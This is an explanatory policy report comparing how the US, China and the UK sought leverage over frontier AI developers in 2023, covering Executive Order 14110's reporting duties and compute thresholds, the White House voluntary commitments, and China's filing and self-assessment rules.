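# Reporting, filing or voluntary testing: how the US, China and the UK sought leverage over frontier AI in 2023

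## What did the three governments do in 2023, and what counts as leverage?

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI models as systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones in existence. A model at the frontier one year can therefore fall behind it the next. In mid-2023, frontier models included OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2.

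In 2023, three governments set out to oversee the companies that build frontier AI models. The United States ordered developers to report on their training and safety tests. China required a security assessment and a filing for AI services offered to the public. The United Kingdom relied on companies to volunteer unreleased models for government testing. What each government gained depended on its leverage, meaning its ability to learn what a developer is doing and to change it.

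### How a model gets from plan to release

A developer starts work on a frontier model long before anyone outside the company sees it. It plans a training run and secures a computing cluster, a large set of specialised chips wired together in a data centre. During the run, software adjusts billions of internal numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts its training data well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in the run, usually written as a power of ten (10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros). According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), computing needs at the frontier grow about fourfold a year.

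The finished weights are computer files. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, so theft is a worry from this point on. The developer usually trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then tests it. Part of the testing is red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model show dangerous abilities or break its rules so that the developer can find the faults.

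Release comes last. Some developers keep the weights and offer access through an app or a programming interface, so they can still patch or withdraw the model. Others publish the weights. Anyone can then run or alter these open-weight models, and no later order can recall the copies.

A government can step in at any of these stages. Before training, it can watch the chips and data centres, which are expensive and hard to hide. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, and Ritchie and colleagues describe how this led some to argue in 2023 that governments could focus only on a handful of the riskiest models and leave most AI companies alone. Critics replied that this would centralise power and draw attention to speculative dangers. Better algorithms can also make any threshold based on training compute obsolete.

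Between training and release, officials can read the developer's test results or run their own tests while there is still time to fix any problems. At release, they can withhold permission. Afterwards, they can inspect a service, order corrections or suspend it, though for an open-weight model this is too late. A rule that applies only at public release also does not cover a company's internal use of a finished model.

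### From the April draft to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and within a few months it had about 100 million monthly users. The British government at first chose to wait, and in a March 2023 white paper ministers judged specific regulation of the underlying models "premature".

China moved first towards binding rules. On 11 April the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published a draft for comment, available in English as DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). The draft required providers to submit a security assessment to the CAC before offering a generative AI product to the public, and required generated content to be "true and accurate". Under the draft, a provider whose model produced forbidden content had three months to prevent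 a repeat, for instance by retraining the model.

In July the CAC and six other agencies issued a softer final text, in force from 15 August. Providers now had to take "effective measures" to increase accuracy, according to the English translation in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies (*Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023). The agencies dropped the three-month deadline and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for cases that other laws did not cover. They also exempted companies and research bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. They kept the security assessment and the filing, in Article 17, for services able to sway public opinion or mobilise people.

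The US began with voluntary commitments from companies. On 21 July 2023, President Joe Biden convened Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to announce eight commitments, according to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies promised to red-team major new models, with help from outside experts, for biological, chemical and cyber risks and for the ability to copy themselves. They also promised to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and one another, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and publish each new model's capabilities and limits. The other commitments covered watermarks for generated audio and images, research on societal risks, and the use of AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

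The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited promises about particular models to those more powerful than any then released, which excluded GPT-4. The companies intended the promises to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Eight more firms, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, signed on 12 September. For them, the threshold was each company's own most advanced model, which made the promises relevant to firms that trailed the leaders. In *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House called the commitments "an important bridge to government action".

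In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had joined in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. The average for model weight security was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero in that area.

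A zero in these figures can mean that a company disclosed nothing, not necessarily that it did nothing. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, and a firm may have good reasons not to reveal how it protects its weights. But outsiders cannot tell which explanation applies, and that is the more damaging finding. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had created a mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

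Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. He relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence, and gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from developers of the most powerful models. Vice President Kamala Harris left the next day for Britain, where Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

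The summit produced a declaration on the risks of frontier AI with 29 signatories, including China and the United States, and an agreement that governments and developers would work together on testing models. Sunak's government also turned its existing AI taskforce into the AI Safety Institute (AISI), with £100 million in public funding. Peter Kyle, then the opposition's technology spokesman, called for binding requirements and mocked Sunak as an "inaction man".

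### Three problems

The three governments were worried about different things. Chinese regulators worried about what a chatbot might tell the public. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bars false information and content that incites subversion or separatism. The filing duty reflects the same concern, since it depends on a service's influence over public opinion, not on training compute.

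Biden's order was about national security. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks or evading human control.

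In Britain, shortly before the summit, Sunak asked how a government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. He said the only people testing frontier models were their developers, who should not be "marking their own homework".

Strong leverage over one of these problems may not help with another. For example, a regulator that can take a chatbot offline for its political content may still learn nothing about whether the same model could help someone make a pathogen.

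### Reporting, approval and volunteering

A reporting duty requires a company to give the government information, but the company doesn't need permission to act. American banks, for example, must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, but they can accept a deposit without its approval. Prior approval is stricter. A drug company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has accepted the evidence that it is safe and effective. Under voluntary testing, a company chooses to submit its product to outside examiners. British bicycle lock makers, for example, send their locks to a testing body called Sold Secure for a rating. The law doesn't require this, but many insurers ask for a rated lock.

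Politicians blur these categories. In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*, Biden (2023) promised to make companies "prove" that their most powerful systems were safe "before allowing them to be used", which describes prior approval. But Section 4.2 of the order he signed requires developers to provide "information, reports, or records" and has no step at which an official accepts or rejects a model. A company could report alarming test results, release the model the next day and still have met the reporting duty.

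The Chinese procedure is harder to classify. It is prior approval, rather than just a report, if the authority can refuse to accept the filing and the provider may not launch until it is accepted. The April draft explicitly required the assessment "before" a service was offered to the public. Article 17 of the final measures has no such wording, so whether the filing counts as prior approval depends on related rules and on how officials apply them.

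Voluntary arrangements can also become binding. The companies that signed commitments at the White House in July knew that an executive order was coming, because the administration announced it in the same fact sheet as the commitments. They may have signed partly in the hope of milder rules later.

### Five tests of leverage

A government can hold one kind of power over a developer and lack the others. Five questions separate them:

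- Information: what does the government learn, and when?
- Power to stop a release: can it block a model, or make the developer change it?
- Penalties: what does refusal cost?
- Reach: which developers, models and uses does the arrangement cover?
- Durability: who can end it?

In the information test, it matters a lot when officials learn something. News of a planned training run gives them months to prepare, while a test report that arrives on launch day comes too late for that. It also matters who did the testing. Schuett and colleagues assume in their proposals that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and that developers' incentives do not match the public interest. If that is right, a company's account of its own tests is worth less than what a competent government team finds by testing the model directly. But such a team can examine only what the company lets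 it see.

A design can do well on one test and badly on another because each depends on something different. Good information requires access and skilled staff, while stopping a release requires legal authority at the right moment. The power to block a release can also make information harder to get, since a company may open an unreleased model more readily to testers who lack that power. Penalties require a statute, or a customer or investor who cares about compliance. The White House commitments had no penalties, although the signatories included most of the leading American developers.

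A government's leverage over AI companies depends on what its rules cover and where the companies are based. Chinese regulators can order a provider to suspend a public service under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, but Article 2 excludes models that are not offered to the public, however capable they are. Ritchie and colleagues judge that Britain lacks the United States' direct influence over the AI industry, China's economic weight and the European Union's power to shape markets. Even a well-drafted British rule would have to bind companies that are mostly based abroad.

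A measure's legal form can be a poor guide to how long it will last. Biden's order rested on a defence statute, while the July commitments rested only on the companies' word. But a president had issued the order alone, so a successor could revoke it alone, as Donald Trump did on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The voluntary commitments remained in place, though there was still no one assigned to check them.

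## What did the US order make developers report, and what came of it?

Biden's order was in force for 448 days. Section 4.2 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) sets out the reporting duty in about a page, and its wording determined most of what the federal government could learn from developers.

### What the companies owed

The duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a potential dual-use foundation model. They had to tell the government about their training activities, including planned ones, and how they protected training runs against "sophisticated threats", which in practice means well-funded hackers such as foreign intelligence services. An intruder who tampers with a training run could plant a flaw that nobody notices until the model is in use.

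Companies also had to report who owned the weights of such a model, who possessed them, and what physical and digital security protected them. A start-up may own a model whose weights a larger company holds in its data centre, so officials worried about theft would need to know about both companies.

The last thing companies had to report was test results. The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, 270 days to produce guidance on red-teaming. Until the guidance existed, companies had to hand over the results of any red-teaming they had done on four dangers: the model making it easier for non-state groups to get biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and copying itself or spreading. They also had to describe what they had done about the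 findings, such as training the model further or tightening its security.

The order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. This applied to individuals and organisations of any kind, including cloud companies that rent out machines but train no models of their own.

Section 4.2 did not require companies to run tests. A company had to report the results of "any" relevant red-teaming it had conducted, so one that never checked whether its model could help with a pathogen had nothing to report. In principle, this gave developers a reason not to test, although the leading companies had already promised in July to red-team their major models for several of the same dangers. The order also set no standard that a model had to meet.

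Nor does the section let officials hold back a release or examine a model for themselves. The order put off the question of stronger controls by telling the Secretary of Homeland Security to send the president recommendations on "regulating or overseeing" models that might help people make weapons. (Trump's own AI order of June 2026, Executive Order 14409, expressly disclaims any mandatory licensing, as the Center for American Progress points out.)

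Tying the reporting duty to training rather than release had the advantage of also covering models that a company kept for its own use.

### The thresholds in numbers

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model turns on dangerous abilities, including ones that someone could easily add by modifying the model, and sets a minimum size of tens of billions of parameters. Safeguards that stop users from reaching the dangerous abilities do not take a model outside the definition. But a developer cannot measure a model's abilities before training it, and the government wanted to hear about planned training. The order therefore set interim thresholds that a company can calculate in advance, to apply until the Commerce Department chose its own:

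- 10^26 operations of training compute for a general model
- 10^23 operations for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as the sequences of genes or proteins
- for a cluster, a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, from machines in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second

The cluster threshold covered owners who could train a model large enough to meet the general reporting threshold within about a month. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster at the threshold would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days. Real clusters run below their maximum because chips fail or sit idle while they wait for data from one another. At 40% use, a reasonable figure for a large run, training would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

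Reaching that threshold would take about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the leading training chip of 2023, each performing about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The chip is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise, so by that count 50,000 would be enough. The order did not specify a precision, which left the size of a reportable cluster uncertain by a factor of two. Elon Musk's company xAI assembled about 100,000 H100s in Memphis during 2024.

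The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one. A cluster just large enough to be reportable would reach it in 42 minutes at 40% utilization, and a group with only 100 H100s would reach it in about a month. A small company or a well-funded university laboratory could therefore reach it.

The research group Epoch AI estimates from public evidence that training took about 2×10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 4.6×10^26 for xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Meta published its own figure for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. The last column of the table shows how long each training run would take on a cluster exactly at the threshold.

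| Model | Training compute (operations) | Share of the 10^26 threshold | Days on a threshold cluster at 40% use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2×10^25 | 20% | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 38% | 11 |
| A model exactly at the threshold | 10^26 | 100% | 29 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6×10^26 | 460% | 133 |

These estimates carry wide margins of error, but the one for GPT-4 would have to be too low by a factor of five for the model to reach the reporting threshold. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and was to administer the reporting requirement, agreed. Citing Epoch, it wrote in the Federal Register (2024) in September 2024 that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use".

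No general model released to the public before Trump revoked the order is known to have used more than 10^26 operations in training. Grok-3 came out four weeks later, but its training run had probably passed that threshold while the order still applied, since Musk said in early January 2025 that the main phase had finished. EvolutionaryScale, an American start-up, said in June 2024 that it had used about 10^24 operations to train the largest version of its protein model ESM3, ten times the order's lower threshold for biological models.

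For most of the time the order was in force, there may therefore have been no finished general model to report. But the duty also covered companies that intended to develop such a model and activities that were only planned. A company with a 10^26-operation training run scheduled for the following spring had to tell the government about the run and the security around it before training began. It also had to report any computing cluster it already had above the reporting threshold. A planned model has no red-team results, so in the order's first year officials could learn more from these reports about what companies were planning than about the dangers of existing models.

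The interim threshold applied to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, but the reporting duty also covered plans. The sensible reading is that a company had to report a plan if the finished model would exceed the threshold, and BIS later proposed wording that made this explicit.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. Omaar (2024) questioned the use of computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. Soon afterwards, in December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report on its model V3 with enough detail to estimate the computation used in training. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8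 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3×10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold, yet V3 competed with the leading American models at the time.

The best argument for the threshold is that no better measure was available at the planning stage. A developer knows its compute budget months ahead and can calculate it without arguing over which abilities are dangerous. The order also directed the Secretary of Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. But lowering them to cover efficient models would have required many more companies to report, most of them with nothing alarming to disclose.

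### Could a defence-production law carry the duty?

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the government get the industrial goods it needed for defence. The order invokes the Act without naming a provision. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memo from July 2024, identified Section 705 as the likely basis, and BIS confirmed this two months later.

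Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, entitles the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", to require reports, to inspect books and premises and to take sworn testimony. Earlier presidents had delegated the power to the Commerce Department, and BIS has mostly used it to survey industries that matter to the armed forces. Its last survey of the American AI sector dated from 1994, according to the memo.

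Someone who wilfully disobeys faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in jail or both, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4555*. The fine is negligible for a developer that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run. The threat of jail is more serious because it applies to individuals, and few executives would risk it to avoid answering a questionnaire. The large developers also had other business with Washington and little to gain from open defiance.

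The Act bars officials from publishing or disclosing confidential information that companies submit, unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defence. According to FindLaw's *50 U.S.C. § 4555*, an official who wilfully leaks such information faces the same maximum fine and jail term. This confidentiality lets developers report more frankly, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what the companies reported or what officials did with it.

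Critics argued that the order misused the Act. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, wrote that Biden's use of it "stretches the statute beyond its textual and historical purposes". On this view, the Act exists to boost production, build stockpiles and give government orders for physical goods priority, and making software companies disclose their safety tests does none of those things. Other opponents said that AI was not a national emergency.

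BIS replied that military suppliers already use AI models, including makers of aircraft, tanks, missile launchers, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software. It argued that the government therefore needed to know how many American companies were building the most capable models, whether those models were reliable enough for uses in which an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It also cited Section 705, which expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support national defence.

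This justifies most of the questions fairly well. It is least convincing for the demand for test results on biological weapons, which have little to do with whether a missile launcher works. The Bureau answered that adversaries might use the models too, and that the results would show whether the government needed to invest in countermeasures. Asking for test results about pathogens is very different from surveying factories, but the argument is not absurd, particularly as Congress has widened the purposes of the Act. In testimony to a House committee, Levin (2025) listed a broader definition of "national defense" among those changes, and the current definition includes homeland security.

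The legal memo called the public arguments against the order "legally dubious". It raised a narrower and better concern, that earlier industrial surveys had each covered an industry at one moment, whereas the order required reports on an "ongoing basis" with no end date. In 1992 George H. W. Bush had objected to peacetime use of the same power, saying that collecting industrial data this way would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. His remark has no legal force, but it shows that concern about the power predates its use on AI.

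Nobody had sued by the time of the memo, and Trump revoked the order before any judge ruled on it. Even a complete victory for the government would have confirmed only a right to information, since nothing in Section 705 lets officials block a model because of what its developer reports.

The order was harder to apply to foreign developers. In practice, those that trained their models abroad didn't have to report anything under Section 4.2(a). For those that rented American computing power, the order relied on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers training large models. The department had a draft ready in January 2024, but it would have revealed only who was training what, not test results.

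### From a survey to a proposed rule

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that the companies "now must share" information on their most powerful systems and report their large computing clusters.

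That wording describes an obligation, and the fact sheet did not say that any company had answered. The public learned little more for months. By July, the Institute for Law & AI had found only social media posts from the department and no published notice of what the companies had to report.

On 11 September 2024, BIS published a proposed rule in the Federal Register to replace the one-off survey with a permanent system. Every quarter, a covered company would email BIS if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a computing cluster above the reporting threshold, or planned to do either in the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The company would have 14 days to correct an incomplete filing and seven days to answer follow-up questions.

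The Bureau's questions had to cover the subjects in Section 4.2, but it also allowed itself to ask for any other information about the safety and reliability of these models, or about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". In theory, officials could have asked about a worrying incident in a laboratory, or about a test that the company had decided not to run, though they could not have ordered the company to run it.

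BIS kept the threshold of 10^26 operations for general models and moved biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that all the machines be in a single data centre. Under that condition, a company could have split its hardware between neighbouring buildings and reported neither. The proposal also stated that a combined multiplication and addition counts as two operations, since a company that counted it as one could have halved its total.

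The rule would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches. It would have counted non-profit bodies such as universities as companies. BIS expected "between zero and 15" companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that would be about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee.

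It is odd that the Bureau gave a range starting at zero more than seven months after it sent out a mandatory survey. Perhaps it wanted to protect its respondents, because the industry was so small that a precise count would almost have been enough to identify them. Perhaps the answers were incomplete, or the companies were planning runs and clusters that did not yet exist. The reason is not clear from the public record.

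The quarterly timetable would have given officials early notice of most large runs, which take months to prepare, but they could still have missed a hurried one. A company might file its notice on 15 April, then decide on 20 April to start an unplanned run on a threshold cluster that day. At 40% use, the run would pass 10^26 operations on 19 May. The company's next notice would not be due until 15 July, and even if BIS sent its questions that afternoon, the company would have until 14 August to answer. By then it could have released the model without breaking the reporting rule.

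Developers would also have sent BIS their test results in reply to its questions, on a schedule set by the calendar rather than by a model's launch. BIS might therefore have received a worrying result months before release or long after it. A duty to report a set number of days before launch would have been far more useful to a government that wanted to act before release, but BIS did not propose one.

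### What became of the reports

On 30 October 2024, the order's first anniversary, the administration gave its fullest public account of the results. The White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) stated that companies "have notified" the Commerce Department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they possessed. This is good evidence that the department received every main kind of required information except, perhaps, on the custody of weights, which the fact sheet did not mention. It also means that at least one company probably reported, although some reports may have covered plans or tests for models below the formal threshold.

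The administration was listing its own achievements, so it was not a neutral source, and its claim lacked detail. The fact sheet did not name the companies or give the number of reports. Nor did it describe any finding, or anything that an official or company did differently because of one. It also mentioned that the US AI Safety Institute had begun testing new models under voluntary agreements with two developers, so some of what the government knew about frontier models by then may not have come from the order.

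The proposed rule never took effect. Comments closed on 11 October 2024, and the rule was still only a proposal on 15 November, when AGORA archived it as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Even if BIS had moved unusually fast and finished the rule that autumn, the first quarterly notices would have been due on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The 10^26 threshold lasted slightly longer in an export-control rule of January 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that this rule applied the threshold to the weights of closed models.

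Nobody outside the government can say whether any report changed a decision. No public document shows an official intervening because of a red-team result, or a company delaying a model after BIS asked about it. This is weak evidence that neither happened, because the confidentiality rule would have kept such exchanges private. Even without intervention, the duty may have led developers to test more carefully, because they knew officials would read the results. But companies were already expanding their tests for other reasons, and we can't tell how much the duty added.

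The files would have had some value even if nobody acted on them immediately. An agency that knows where the large clusters are and who plans to train on them can write better rules later and respond faster in an emergency. But that value builds up over several years, and the survey went out only 360 days before the order was revoked. A single round of answers about plans for 2024 soon goes out of date.

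Revoking the order removed the instruction to collect reports, but the president kept the legal power to require them under Section 705 of the Defense Production Act. BIS could send AI developers another mandatory survey without a new law, so the obstacle to a new reporting duty since January 2025 has been political rather than legal. Congress does have to keep renewing the Act. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, records a lapse in October and November 2025. Congress then extended the Act to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Another of the Service's papers, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, describes a bill that would add five more years. Even if the Act expires, Section 705 lets the president keep using the information power for two years.

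States have written their own reporting duties, with larger fines. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses nearly the same compute threshold as Biden's order and puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a transparency report before deploying a new model and report serious safety incidents, according to TensorFeed's *Trump Pulled Federal AI Review Order*. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are well above the Defense Production Act's $10,000 but still small for a company with half a billion dollars in revenue. Neither law requires a developer to wait for state approval before releasing a model. Because both are statutes, no governor can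 revoke them alone, but Congress can override them. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, notes that the sponsor's summary lists both among the state laws the bill would displace. The commentary also warns that the bill has no clause tying that displacement to the new federal duties, so if a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the state rules would not come back into force.

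## What must a developer in China do before releasing a model?

Under China's Interim Measures, a developer can train a model of any size without telling the internet regulator. Its filing duties begin only when it wants to offer the model to the public, whereas Biden's reporting duty began when a company planned a training run. But China's requirements at that stage are much more demanding than the US ones were. The company must test its model against published pass marks, submit the results, give officials accounts so they can run their own tests, and wait for a filing number.

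The Interim Measures omit most of this procedure, so a developer that relied on their text alone would launch too early. Their 24 articles mention a security assessment and an algorithm filing, and the rules they cite for the filing let a company complete it after launch.

### Who has to comply

Article 2 applies the Measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. Under Article 22, this includes supplying a model through a programming interface. In DigiChina's translation, the April draft also covered research and development itself. According to Mondaq's legal commentary *企业AI备案了吗*, the July exemption for non-public work lets a company run a question-answering tool for its own staff without filing, though the company must still follow the law on personal data and trade secrets.

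The Measures do not define "the public", so it is unclear whether they cover sales to other businesses. A law firm's guide for foreign companies, Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), describes two readings. Under the narrow reading, the Measures do not cover a service sold to a few named companies for internal use. Under the broad reading, they cover a standard product that any business can buy, as well as a model that customers build into products for outsiders.

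The Measures also leave a gap around open-weight models, because they regulate services and do not mention publishing a model's weights. A company that runs a downloaded, unfiled model as a public service under its own name will usually need to file, according to Mondaq. The text does not make clear whether the original developer must also file if it offers no service of its own.

Article 20, which had no counterpart in the April draft, covers services provided from abroad. If such a service breaks Chinese rules, the CAC notifies "relevant organs" to take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it. Jincheng Tongda & Neal consider it impractical for a foreign company to serve the Chinese public directly from an overseas model. Foreign companies usually work through a mainland subsidiary that builds on a Chinese model. Mercedes-Benz, for example, uses a ByteDance model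 for its in-car assistant. Siemens took the harder route of filing its own model, in December 2025.

### How the July text differs from the April draft

The agencies softened several other provisions besides relaxing the accuracy rule and dropping the retraining deadline and the fine. The April draft would have required providers to be able to ensure that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, but the July version only required them to take effective measures to improve it on those points. The agencies also removed an article requiring users to give their real identities, but this changed little because the Cybersecurity Law, on which the draft had based that duty, still applied.

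The April draft required a security assessment for every generative AI product offered to the public. The final text limits this requirement to products able to sway opinion or mobilise people, but does not define that group. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) finds that in practice the duty still covers all public-facing AI services, including chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces open to users.

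Some provisions stayed strict, and one became stricter. Article 9 makes a provider responsible for what its model generates, as the producer of that content, so a chatbot company cannot blame the user who typed the question. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The April draft did not include the reporting duty.

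Article 19 lets officials inspect a service after launch and gives them a broader right to information than Section 4.2 of Biden's order does. On request, the provider must explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled it and how its algorithms work, and must give technical help. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential.

For penalties, Article 21 refers first to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can warn a provider, criticise it publicly or order corrections, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The April draft had also allowed them to terminate the service. The agencies also dropped a fine of at most about $14,000, which would have mattered much less to a large chatbot business than a suspension.

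### Algorithm filing, model filing and registration

Article 17 requires providers to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions", in AGORA's translation, and to complete the filing formalities in the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. The CAC and other agencies wrote those rules for systems that choose what appears in a news feed or a list of search results. Article 24 of those rules gives a company ten working days after it starts a service to file. On a literal reading, a chatbot company could therefore launch first and file up to two weeks later.

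*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by Bit Wise for the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on interviews held between April and June 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided AI companies through the process. The lawyers said that in practice developers face a "dual registration system". They must still make the old algorithm filing, which is mostly a formality, and must also make a separate filing for generative models, which involves repeated official tests. One lawyer said that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

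A lighter procedure, registration (dengji), covers products that directly use a model someone else has already filed. Local cyberspace offices handle it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. A product normally still qualifies if the company writes prompts for the filed model or connects it to a company's documents. A company that retrains the model so heavily that it controls a separate one must make a model filing. No public rule specifies how much retraining that takes, according to Mondaq. By the end of October 2026, the authorities had listed 1,245 filed services and 955 registered products, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

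| | Algorithm filing | Model filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | The algorithm behind a service that can sway opinion | A public service running on the provider's own or heavily retrained model | A public product that directly uses a filed model |
| Deadline | Ten working days after launch, under the 2022 rules | Before launch | Before launch |
| Authority | The CAC, through an online system | Provincial office, then the central CAC | Local office |
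| Assessment report | Yes | Yes, with test results | No |
| Depth of review | Mainly a check of the documents | Documents and tests of the model | A simpler review |

### The self-assessment

A start-up in Guangzhou that has trained its own model and wants to offer it as a public chatbot begins with the algorithm filing. The municipal government's guide to all three procedures, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, describes the steps. The start-up first submits its company details online. Once officials have accepted them, it adds a signed commitment, an account of how it meets its safety responsibilities, a self-assessment and a description for publication. It then reports to the provincial cyberspace office, which gives it the form for the model filing.

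Next the start-up has to assess the model, or pay a third party to do so. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, first set out the test requirements in technical document TC260-003, published in February 2024. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated it as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, kept the document's main numbers and came into force on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard, which is titled *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) in English translation. Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei helped draft both documents, and DeepSeek helped draft the second.

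Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of the Core Socialist Values, such as inciting subversion, harming the country's image or promoting violence. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement or leaking trade secrets, and seven concern individual rights, including privacy and reputation. The last two are inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

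The start-up begins with its training data. Before collecting from a source such as a website, it must check a sample, and it may not use the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means that it contains one of the first 29 risks. It checks again after collection, then filters everything it has kept and samples the result.

The developer also needs a list of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, to filter data and catch users' forbidden requests. The list should have at least 200 keywords for each of the eight political and public-order risks and at least 100 for each type of discrimination.

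For the model itself, the start-up writes three banks of questions and updates them monthly. The largest has at least 2,000 questions meant to draw out harmful answers, including at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the others. Another has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer.

The third bank also has at least 500 questions, which the model should answer. They cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age, health and other topics. Developers therefore can't comply simply by building a chatbot that refuses anything about politics.

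| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% free of listed risks | 160 |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all data | 98% free of listed risks | 2% of the sample |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | 90% free of listed risks | 100 |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
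| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

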